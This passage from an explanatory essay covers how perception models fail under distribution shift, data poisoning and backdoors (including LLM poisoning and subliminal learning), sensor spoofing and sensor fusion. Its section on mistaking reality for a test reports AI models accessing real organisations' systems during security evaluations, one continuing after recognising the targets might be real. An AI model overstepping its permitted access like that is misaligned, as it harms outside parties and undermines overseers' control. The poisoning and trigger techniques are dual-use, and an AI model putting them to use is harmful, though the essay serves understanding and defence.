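Sea radar provides a harder test because the shifts come from real weather. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 groups of recordings that one coastal radar made over three days in calmer and rougher seas. They trained eight detectors, each on a single group, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70. They compared the estimates with the true labels, giving equal weight to each range of true error rates so that many easy cases wouldn't outweigh a few bad ones.

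In deciding whether an echo contained a target, ATC's estimates were off by 27.09 points. It underestimated the error most when the detector was doing worst, which is when an operator most needs a warning. Two new methods were off by 3.76 and 2.17 points.

The new methods compare the detector's outputs with the class proportions in the training data. Suppose half the training echoes contained a target, but in rough seas the detector reports a target in only 20% of echoes. If half the echoes still contain a target, at least 30% of the outputs are wrong. This is true however confident the detector is, which explains much of the improvement.

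These methods assume that the class proportions stay the same. That is probably true of these recordings, since the radar was watching the same stretch of sea and two of the targets were fixed buoys. At the ford, a wet winter could double the share of deep-water frames, and these methods would count many correct "impassable" outputs as errors. They would also miss the problem with the sheen, because the model outputs "impassable" exactly as often as it did in the simulator.

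### Why no estimator works everywhere

Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment can be determined only if the labelled training data, the unlabelled deployment data and the assumptions together allow just one P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. Otherwise, more than one P(Y|X) fits the data and assumptions, and the classifier may be more accurate under one than under another. So no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift between training and deployment.

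The murky pictures from the first section show how large the difference can be. In a training set with equal numbers of deep and shallow cases, 40% of the deep ones and 10% of the shallow ones were murky, so 25% of all pictures were murky. Suppose a simple model outputs "deep" for every murky picture and "shallow" for every clear one. It is wrong in 35% of cases. In use, only 13% of the pictures are murky. There are at least two explanations:

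- In covariate shift, a murky picture still has an 80% chance of showing deep water and a clear one a 40% chance. The model's error rate is 0.13 × 0.2 + 0.87 × 0.4, or about 37%.
- If deep water has become rarer but looks the same as before, 10% of cases are now deep. The error rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 15%.

The pictures fit both explanations equally well. The second is more plausible at a ford, where the depth causes the picture, but the council would know that from physics and perhaps rainfall records.

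Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of choosing the wrong explanation in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. A drop in recorded activity may mean that customers are listening less, or that a software fault has replaced some of their activity counts with zeros. The researchers simulated both causes and measured how far three estimates of the model's F1 score (here on a scale from 0 to 1) were from the truth:

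| What really changed | Estimate assumes no change | Estimate assumes customers changed | Estimate assumes records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each specialised method was accurate only when its assumption was true. When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed worked better. Leest and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the software that produces the records, so that engineers can see whether a step has failed. The ford's operator could inspect the lens before concluding that darker pictures mean worse weather.

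### When unfamiliar inputs are detectable

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) examine whether a detector can learn to recognise OOD inputs when it has seen only ordinary ones. Perfect detection is impossible if the same picture can come from either the ordinary source or the OOD source. They prove that two sources with no overlap can still make every detector fail. After any finite number of ordinary pictures, infinitely many boundaries between ordinary and OOD still fit what the detector has seen.

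Detection becomes learnable with stronger assumptions, for example that every OOD picture is more than a known distance τ from every ordinary one. The detector can then accept any picture within τ of an ordinary one it has seen and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD picture, and its false alarms become rarer as it sees more ordinary ones. There may be no number of pictures that is enough for every site, unless the developers also know a limit on how widely the ordinary pictures vary. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for sources that don't overlap, if one of them has a smooth enough probability density.

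They suggest that real data may often have such helpful properties, which would explain why OOD detectors work reasonably well in practice despite pessimistic theory. A developer still has to justify the choice of τ. Even a perfect OOD detector would not flag the sheen, because the training pictures contained it.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

A system can also mistake reality for a simulation. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Test environments often contain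 realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance was not clear evidence that it was real.

The two situations did not look exactly alike, and signs that the targets were real emerged during the runs. One model recognised this in its written reasoning in all four of its runs but continued each time, twice because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Another considered that its target might be real but rejected the idea, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The third stopped after concluding that its target was real because the target had no connection to the exercise. This is Anthropic's own account of six runs, and the company cautions that they were not a controlled comparison. Checking the network connections before the tests could have exposed the false assumption without relying on the models to notice it.

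### What breaks the tie

At the ford, labels are the most direct way to find out which world the council is in. If the council measures the depth for n randomly chosen frames, the chance that none of them shows the sheen is 0.9ⁿ. With 29 measurements, it has a 95% chance of including at least one sheen frame, which would expose the error. If it deliberately measures the hollow when the sheen is visible, one measurement is enough. Even a million unlabelled pictures would not help it find out. Li and colleagues also recommend a small labelled sample when a severe shift may have changed the link between confidence and correctness.

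A different sensor helps if its readings differ between the two worlds. A depth gauge in the hollow might read 15 cm in one and 60 cm in the other, while a second camera next to the first would record the same sheen. Even a gauge record without matching pictures can be useful. If it shows that the ford is too deep 14% of the time, but the model outputs "impassable" for only 4% of frames, at least 10% of the outputs must be wrong. Zang and colleagues prove the general form of this bound. The bound doesn't identify which outputs are wrong, but it gives the council a reason to look for them.

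The council could also change the scene so that the two worlds no longer look the same. If it stands a striped pole in the hollow, shallow water will leave most of the stripes visible and deep water will cover them. The existing camera can then capture the difference, although the model will need new training to use the stripes.

Finally, the council can rely on an assumption if it has good reason to believe it. For example, it could survey the roadbed, fill the hollow and cover the crossing with concrete. It could then assume that the same waterline always means the same depth, as long as somebody inspects the concrete after each flood.

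## What if someone has tampered with the training data?

So far, the ford's model has gone wrong only by accident. Someone who can change its training data can make it go wrong on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. An attacker may have any of three aims:

- To make the model worse in general, for instance by swapping labels at random. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) traces this kind of attack to work from 2012 on an older type of classifier. An ordinary test reveals the damage, because accuracy falls.
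- To bias the model on chosen cases, for instance by labelling white vans in deep water "passable". A test reveals this only if it includes enough white vans in deep water.
- To plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output when a chosen trigger appears. The ford's model might work normally until somebody puts a certain sticker on the marker post, and then output "passable" at any depth.

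An attacker can plant a backdoor without mislabeling any pictures, which is called clean-label poisoning. If the attacker adds the sticker only to pictures of shallow water, every label is correct, but the model can still learn that the sticker means shallow water. The result is much like an accidental shortcut, except that somebody chose the cue and knows how to use it.

### Why 10,000 clean images don't help

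In *BadNets*, an early demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added a small bright mark to the corner of some training images of handwritten digits and changed their labels to the next digit up. On the standard test set of 10,000 images, none of which had the mark, a network trained on clean data got 0.50% wrong and the backdoored network, trained on the altered data, got 0.48% wrong. A developer choosing between them by test score would have picked the backdoored one. When the researchers added the mark to test images, that network labeled them as the next digit up more than 99% of the time.

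A few triggered images in the test set would hardly change the result. If ten of the 10,000 images contained the mark, the backdoored network would make about 58 mistakes instead of 48. Chance alone moves such a count by about seven in either direction, so the tester would have little reason to suspect anything.

The 3/n rule doesn't help either. A perfect score on 10,000 clean pictures would put the error rate of the ford's model below about 0.03%, but only for pictures drawn at random. An attacker with a sticker decides when the trigger appears, and when it does, the error rate on deep water could be close to 100%.

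Testers could try possible triggers, but there are far too many to try them all. A four-by-four grid of black and white squares allows 65,536 patterns, and each can also vary in colour, size and position.

### Stop signs, mugs and lidar

Gu and colleagues then trained three backdoored detectors on US traffic signs, using a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger. The detectors classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean pictures was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an untampered detector. The bomb version was easier to detect than the others, because its accuracy on speed-limit signs was 76.3%, and a tester could have noticed that the untampered detector scored 88.3%. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign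 with 95% confidence, though this was a single sign.

Later research has looked for triggers that work more reliably in the physical world. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an ordinary mug as the trigger and reports that it activates the backdoor across different distances and viewing angles. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses interactions between objects in a scene rather than the appearance of any one object. It counts an attack as successful if the detector misclassifies or misses an object, and reports success rates above 98% with one trigger and above 95% with several.

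Lidar detectors are vulnerable too. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who alters a small part of a public dataset, including its labels, but has no access to the developer's training process. The attacker later puts a physical trigger on a vehicle, and the detector draws its box too small or misses the vehicle. They report a 93.5% success rate, using lidar and camera data they recorded outdoors. The attack also worked on models that combine a camera with lidar, so a second sensor gives little protection if both sensors feed the same poisoned model.

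Not all of these attacks have been tested on a real sensor. *Mirage: a Clean-Label Backdoor against LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named study of missing pictures, simulated its trigger and left testing with a live lidar for future work.

### Ways into a synthetic-data pipeline

Rendered pictures depend on 3D models and textures, which developers often download from shared libraries. An attacker could add an unusual decal to a van in such a library. The decal alone probably wouldn't create a backdoor, because the simulator sets the water's depth and the label. If the van appears equally often at every depth, the decal doesn't help the model predict depth. The risk is greater when the library supplies complete scenes, since the attacker can then make the decal appear only in shallow water.

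A tampered image generator is more dangerous because it controls the whole picture. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained generators to add a faint pattern to every picture of one class and draw the other classes normally. A developer who asked for that class by name got correctly labelled pictures that carried the pattern. The researchers then trained classifiers on an equal mix of generated and real pictures.

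On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the classifiers then assigned between 63% and nearly 100% of the triggered pictures to the attacker's class, depending on the pattern. Again, the ordinary test did not reveal the tampering. With the most successful pattern, the classifier was right on 94.20% of clean pictures, compared with 94.53% for one trained with an untampered generator, a difference of 33 pictures out of 10,000. A classifier trained without synthetic pictures scored 93.8%, so the developer would have seen the tampered generator as an improvement.

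Tampering with an existing generator was harder. When Lu and colleagues continued training Stable Diffusion, a widely used public generator, on triggered pictures, the attack succeeded only 2.5% of the time. A more elaborate method raised this to 46.5%, and a different pattern reached 63.7%. They made the patterns stronger in the test than in training, one of them 2.5 times as strong, so these rates may overstate what an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed could achieve.

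An attacker could also exploit automatic labelling. The teacher model behind Depth Anything V2 labelled 62 million photographs. If such a teacher had a backdoor, it would mislabel any photograph that contained the trigger, and the student models trained on its labels would learn the error. But if none of the photographs contained the trigger, the students couldn't learn the backdoor. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that ordinary poisoning rarely spread through synthetic text for the same reason, because the prompts developers use to generate data seldom contain the trigger. The paper presents an attack that gets around this by hiding the poison in harmless text. Lu and colleagues' attack avoids the problem in another way, since developers can't generate examples of a class without asking for it.

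Finally, anyone can put pictures on a website and wait for developers to collect them. Earlier backdoor attacks on generators required some control over the training process, according to *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025), which presents an attack that requires control only of the training data. A poisoned picture could therefore reach the ford's model through a generator trained on web pictures, even if the model's developers never collected any from the web.

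### How many poisoned examples does it take?

Researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggests that larger datasets are safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

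The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The poisoned text made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than 20 times smaller, yet the attack remained about as effective. The team found a similar pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

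A very small share of poisoned data may be enough to compromise a perception model. Suppose 250 of 62 million scraped photographs are poisoned. If developers check 1,000 at random, there is a 0.4% chance that the sample includes even one poisoned photograph. They would have to check about 740,000 to raise that chance to 95%, and they would still have to recognise the poisoned photograph.

But the study doesn't show that 250 pictures are enough to backdoor a camera or lidar model, because it tested only text. A phrase looks the same every time, while a model has to recognise a physical trigger at many sizes and angles. Image training also often crops pictures and changes their colours at random, which may damage a trigger. So the number of poisoned pictures could have quite a different effect. When Lu and colleagues put the pattern in only half of the target-class pictures used to train the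 generator, success rates fell to between 14% and 76%. This halved both the number and the share of poisoned pictures, so the result can't show which matters more.

Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a language model into a safe assistant.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

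In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it, which can happen without anyone intending it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" language model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. Sometimes the student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

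The main explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same parameters, θ₀. Suppose the love of cats moved the teacher to θ₀ + εv, where v is a direction of length 1 and ε is the distance. Training on the numbers moves the student by δ. The squared distance between the student and the teacher then changes by

|δ|² − 2ε(δ · v)

If δ is small enough and points even slightly in the direction of v, the change is negative and the student moves closer to the teacher. Training the student to produce the teacher's numbers can therefore also give it some of the teacher's preference for cats.

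A shared starting point makes subliminal learning much stronger, but it isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared small language models. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of the students chose the target animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both their initial parameters and the order of their training data, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

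The effect also depends on how the student is trained and prompted. Nief and colleagues trained students by adding a small adapter to the model instead of changing all its parameters. With the same background instructions as in training, one student at the best adapter size named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, although Tang and colleagues found it in a small model trained that way.

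The effect also occurs in models that process pictures. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained a teacher model to prefer pictures of pandas, then had it count coloured shapes and output numbers in a range set by the count. A student trained only on the correct answers chose the panda from six animal pictures 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for a control student. This 9.9-point gap was the largest in the study, and it shrank to 1.6 points when the teacher chose its numbers more randomly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that an image generator drew cats more often when it used a model trained only on numbers from a teacher that favoured cats.

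These experiments show that checking generated data for wrong or suspicious content isn't enough to rule out a transfer. But a preference for pandas is different from a mistake about what a picture shows, so the experiments don't establish that a teacher that underestimates water depth would pass on that error through unrelated labels.

Researchers have found some ways to weaken the effect. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens (words or pieces of words) in each sequence carried about 70% of the measured signal. It also cites earlier evidence that leaving out such tokens during training weakens the transfer. But according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing prevention methods require developers to know which trait the teacher might pass on. Using a student from a different model family is a simpler precaution, and Tang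 and colleagues' results suggest that it would usually leave only a small effect.

### Finding the poison

Developers can look for poisoned pictures in a model's internal features. For each class, they calculate the average features μ and the direction v in which the features vary most. They then give each picture a score,

((h − μ) · v)²

where h is the picture's features, and remove the pictures with the highest scores. This assumes that the poisoned pictures are a small minority and that their features differ clearly from the rest.

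Suppose the trigger shifts the features by a distance a, and a share π of the class contains it. The poisoned pictures then lie (1 − π)a from the average and the clean ones πa. If π is 5%, the poisoned pictures are 19 times as far away and stand out. If π is 50%, both groups are equally far away, and the score can't be used to tell them apart. Lu and colleagues' generator would produce a 50% share, because every synthetic picture of the target class carries the trigger and half the pictures are synthetic. Attackers can also design poisoned pictures whose features overlap with those of clean ones, which has defeated such defences in experiments.

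Another approach is to search for the trigger in the finished model. Neural Cleanse, a widely used tool, calculates for each class the smallest change that makes the model assign any picture to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it may have a backdoor. The tool measures this with an anomaly index,

|s − m| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where s is the size of the change for one class, m is the median over all classes, and MAD is the median distance from m. It flags a model if the index of a suspiciously small change is above 2. In a ten-class model with a median of 100 pixels, a MAD of 10 and one class at 20 pixels, that class has an index of 5.4.

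This assumes that the trigger is small and changes the picture in much the same way each time. Lu and colleagues tested two backdoors whose faint patterns cover the whole picture, and Neural Cleanse flagged neither. A trigger based on how objects interact would also be hard to find as a patch of pixels. A more basic problem is that the ford's model has only two classes. Both are equally far from the median, so the index is always 0.67 and can never reach 2.

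### Removing it or limiting its effect

Retraining on trusted data can weaken a backdoor if it changes the parameters that contain the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored US sign detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs and left the earlier layers unchanged, a common way to save time. The new detector was right on 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A detector without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so part of the backdoor had survived. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Developers who don't know the trigger can't measure how much of the backdoor is left.

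A related method, fine-pruning, removes the neurons that are least active on clean pictures, on the assumption that they contain the backdoor. Lu and colleagues found no amount of pruning that both removed their backdoors and kept the classifier accurate.

Certified defences give a mathematical guarantee instead. A simple version divides the training pictures into 501 parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. Each picture belongs to only one part, so each picture an attacker adds can change at most one vote. If 400 models vote "impassable" and 101 vote "passable", the result stays the same with up to 149 poisoned pictures, whatever the trigger looks like. This method lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only about a five-hundredth of the data.

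The guarantee also requires a limit on how many pictures the attacker can affect. A tampered generator could affect every synthetic picture, which would make the guarantee worthless. The guarantee is also worthless if all 501 models start from one downloaded network that already has a backdoor.

Developers can also control where their data and models come from. Gu and colleagues found that people often downloaded trained models in ways that would let an attacker substitute a backdoored one. A digital signature can confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher's data was clean. Signed records from cameras have a similar limit. A record can also be accurate in saying that a generator made a picture even if someone had tampered with the generator.

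The records are most useful once somebody discovers a problem. If the ford's developers know which library, generator or website each picture came from, they can remove everything from the bad source and train a new model from scratch. They also need to keep the original data and know which models labelled it. A council that bought only the finished model couldn't do any of this itself, so it should ask for those records before it buys.

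## When does a sensor reading fail to confirm what it seems to show?

Suppose the council has bought a flood model that has no backdoor and produces the right word for every accurate picture. The sign can still be wrong, because the model receives only what the sensor delivers. The signal from the scene may be ambiguous, the sensor may be faulty, or somebody may be feeding it a false signal.

### Mirrors, glass and water

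A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. It then calculates the distance to whatever reflected the pulse:

r = c · t / 2

A lidar calculates distance as ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay between sending a pulse and detecting its echo. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. It gives the right distance only if the pulse travelled in a straight line through air and the echo came from the lidar's own pulse.

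A mirror can redirect a lidar pulse and make an object appear in the wrong place. If a flat mirror stands 10 m ahead at an angle of 45 degrees, with a wall 5 m to its side, the pulse travels 10 m to the mirror and 5 m to the wall, then returns the same way. The lidar reports a wall 15 m straight ahead, where there may be open road, and whatever stands behind the mirror is missing from the data. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how somebody could use mirrors to make objects appear or vanish without electronics. In its tests, run in the CARLA simulator, the false data disrupted Autoware, an open-source driving program, and led to hazardous driving. Because the tests were simulated, they show how the software responds to such data but not how reliably a mirror on a real street would produce it.

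Clear glass lets most of a lidar pulse through, so the lidar may detect the room behind a window and miss the window. This ambiguity also causes errors in depth labels from real sensors. Still water can reflect a slanting pulse away from the lidar, so no echo returns. A missing echo can therefore mean open space, a very dark surface or a flooded road.

Water also distorts distances, because light travels about 1.33 times faster in air than in water. A green laser that reaches the roadbed through 30 cm of clear water will give a depth of 40 cm unless the software corrects for this. To a camera looking straight down, 40 cm of clear water looks only about 30 cm deep. The corrections are simple, but the software can apply them only if it has already detected the water.

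### Faults and drift

A pressure gauge on the roadbed avoids these optical problems. At depth h, the total pressure is

p = p_air + ρ · g · h

where ρ is the density of water and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Each centimetre of water adds about 1 hectopascal (hPa). A cheap gauge may measure the total pressure and subtract a fixed value for the air. If a storm lowers the air pressure by 20 hPa, the gauge reads about 20 cm too low, so 45 cm of water comes out as 25 cm and the sign changes to "passable". The gauge is working as designed, but its error is largest in the weather that causes floods. A second gauge in the open air would supply the missing number.

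Drift is a slow change in a sensor's output when the thing it measures stays the same. If the gauge's zero point falls by 1 cm a month, no single reading looks odd, but after a year 40 cm of water reads as 28 cm. The council can catch this when the ford is dry and the gauge should read zero. A gauge stuck at zero would pass that check, so somebody also needs to compare it with a measuring stick when there is water in the ford.

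### False echoes

A lidar's receiver registers light of the right wavelength from any source, and sensor spoofing exploits this. In an injection attack, an attacker's laser pulses make the lidar report points where there is nothing. In a removal attack, the pulses interfere with the real echoes so that an object disappears from the data.

Early LiDAR spoofing attacks had little effect on a complete perception system. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that simply replaying known spoofing signals did not make Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, detect any fake obstacles. A real car produced many more LiDAR points over a much wider angle than the fake signals did.

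The equipment has since improved. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at a security conference in 2025, built a roadside device that follows an approaching car's lidar from up to 110 m away. They drove a car past a pedestrian standing beside the lane on a private road and measured how often the device hid the pedestrian from the detection software. They tested one lidar without pulse fingerprinting, a feature that helps a lidar recognise its own pulses, and one with it. At 60 km/h, the results were:

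| Distance to pedestrian | Hidden, no fingerprinting | Detected without attack | Hidden, with fingerprinting | Detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

The result for the lidar without fingerprinting is strong. Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time, so a car that first detects the pedestrian at 25 m has only 5 m, or 0.3 seconds, to start braking.

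The result for the other lidar is harder to interpret because, at 20 to 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. A 50% success rate at that range is therefore no evidence that the laser had any effect. The attack clearly worked at longer distances, but a car that detects the pedestrian again at 35 m may still have room to stop.

### How realistic are the attacks?

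A person drove the car in the 60 km/h tests. Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle that Autoware was driving, but at much lower speeds. At up to 5 km/h, the vehicle hit an inflatable mock car that the device had hidden. At up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. The researchers consider similar results very likely at high speed, which is plausible given the 60 km/h tests, but they did not run the whole experiment at that speed. The device also needs a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. Commercial robotaxis may have defences that the open-source Autoware software lacks.

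The effect of a lidar attack depends heavily on whether the vehicle relies on lidar alone. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) misleads a robot about its own location, but it assumes that the robot follows a known route and uses neither motion sensors nor satellite navigation. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces each attack through the rest of the driving system and finds that hiding an object leads to a collision if the attack is nearly continuous, the object is close, and lidar dominates the combined sensor data.

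The most direct evidence on cameras in commercial products comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They put stickers designed to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from recognition software in front of four popular car models. The camera records the sticker correctly, so this is an attack on the model. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. The low average doesn't mean that any one car is safe, because an attack could succeed every time against a particular function of a particular car.

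Wang and colleagues suspect that memory explains much of the difference. Once the software in these cars detects a sign, it keeps the result until the car passes the sign, which makes real signs harder to hide and fake ones more effective. To hide a sign, an attack must succeed at every moment when the software could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each, it hides the sign throughout the approach only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. A fake sign has to be detected only once, so even with a 10% chance at each moment, the software would report it in 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% of approaches.

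Another survey, *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), reviewed 48 studies of attacks on automated vehicles' perception and also found too little real-world testing. A published success rate usually describes one sensor and one detector under conditions the researchers chose. It can show that a weakness exists, but an operator can't use it as the probability that an attack on a whole vehicle will succeed.

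### Ships at an airport

Interference with satellite navigation is already common. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of weak radio signals from several satellites. Jamming drowns these signals in noise, so the receiver may lose its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver reports a wrong position with no sign of a fault.

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel first struck Iran, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the waters of Iran, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reports this count from the shipping-intelligence firm Windward. Some ships appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant or on Iranian land. Armed forces jam and spoof GPS signals mainly to divert drones and missiles, so the merchant ships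 were not the targets.

The error also spread to other ships through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to avoid collisions. AIS broadcasts each ship's position, normally taken from its satellite receiver. A captain who checks the chart display against the ship's own AIS position will find that they match, because both come from the same false signal. A radar range to a known headland would be a better check.

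### Three sensors and one cause

Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, each of which misses 1% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, all three sensors miss the same obstacle with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million obstacles.

Now suppose that in 0.1% of cases a shared cause, such as heavy spray from a lorry, makes all three miss. Each sensor still misses 1% of obstacles in total, so its miss rate in the remaining cases is (0.01 − 0.001) / 0.999 ≈ 0.9%. The probability that all three miss is then

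0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

or once in a thousand obstacles. Joint failure has become about a thousand times likelier, although tests of each sensor alone would give the same 1% as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A fourth sensor would not help if the spray blinded it too, and neither would improving the three sensors in clear weather.

Testers can look for a shared cause without waiting for a triple miss by counting how many of the obstacles that the camera missed the lidar missed too. This should be about 1 in 100 if the sensors are independent, but it is about 11 in 100 with the shared cause. At a miss rate of 1%, testers need about 10,000 obstacles to collect 100 camera misses, whereas directly confirming a joint failure rate of one in a million would take about three million obstacles without a triple miss.

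The same calculation applies to models trained in one simulator. Suppose the car uses a separate model for each of its three sensors, and the simulator contains no fallen trees. If fallen trees make up 0.1% of real obstacles and all three models miss them, joint failures are again about a thousand times more likely than if the models failed independently. Tests in the same simulator can't reveal this, and the models' misses in those tests may look independent.

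Lidar detectors can share a weakness even when their developers start from real recordings. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors of different designs. It simulated an injection attack by adding the lidar points of vehicles recorded elsewhere to real recordings from Waymo cars. In the hardest setting, the detectors reported between 32% and 54% of these phantom vehicles. The detector that performed worst on ordinary data accepted the fewest phantoms, while three of the best accepted about half.

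Zhang and colleagues blame a common training method. To give a detector more examples, developers copy objects from one scene and paste them into another, often where a real object would hide something behind it or be hidden itself. A detector trained this way may learn to accept impossible arrangements of points. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. When the researchers gave one detector a memory of the scene, phantoms fooled it slightly more often in five of the six settings, which suggested to them that a lack of memory was not the main problem. Training the same detector with and without the pasted objects would be a more direct test. The researchers also simulated every attack, and they call for tests with real spoofing equipment.

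### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion combines the data from several sensors into one description of the scene. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and a rule combines the outputs. The best rule depends on which error matters more. Suppose each of three independent sensors misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes:

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms | Fake object in one sensor |
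|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if any sensor reports an obstacle | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.97% | car brakes |
| Brake if at least two do | about 1 in 3,400 | 0.03% | car usually drives on |

A car that brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle will rarely miss a real one, but a false reading from a single sensor can stop it. Requiring reports from two sensors prevents this, but the car then misses about 300 times as many real obstacles.

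In early fusion, one model receives the data from all the sensors together and learns how to weigh them, but it doesn't necessarily use one sensor to check another. One of the nine detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested combines lidar with a camera. When they removed all the lidar points in a 20-degree sector around a vehicle but left the camera images unchanged, this detector missed essentially every targeted vehicle, as did the simplest lidar-only detector. These rates probably overstate how often the detectors failed to see a vehicle at all, because a predicted box that overlapped the vehicle by less than 70% counted as a miss. Still, the camera evidently did little to make up for the missing lidar points.

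Khan and colleagues describe the fusion step as a new dependency because an attacker can target how it resolves disagreements between sensors. They simulated an attack that misled the camera with an infrared laser and the lidar with false echoes, and the fused system confidently reported an object that wasn't there. They found a lack of defences that check whether the sensors are consistent with one another. Coordinating both attacks on a moving vehicle would be much harder than simulating them, so using different kinds of sensor still helps protect against attacks.

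A cross-check works best when the system compares the sensors' readings before it merges them. If the lidar shows an empty lane and the camera shows a car, the software can report the conflict and slow the vehicle instead of averaging the two readings.

### Testing a reading by acting

In an active check, the system does something unpredictable and looks for the matching effect in its data. The ford's operator could put a small lamp in view of the camera and switch it on or off at random for each of 20 pictures. A frozen camera would show no change, and an old recording would have only a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of matching the pattern. The lamp test confirms that the picture is current, but it doesn't measure the depth of muddy water. To measure that, the operator would have to lower a weight to the roadbed.

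Newer lidars use the same principle. Some vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats injection attacks that depend on predicting the next pulse. Lidars with pulse fingerprinting send pulses in pairs, vary the gap within each pair, and accept only echoes with the right gap. If there were 100 possible gaps, a single false pair would have a 1% chance of being accepted. But an attacker who could make 300 independent attempts during one measurement would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A more complex fingerprint would make a chance match less likely, but Sato and colleagues point out that it would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

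Attacks that flood the lidar with pulses are also easier to notice because they leave a distinctive random scatter of points. Sato and colleagues think software could detect this scatter fairly easily. The car could then treat that direction as unseen rather than empty, and slow down.

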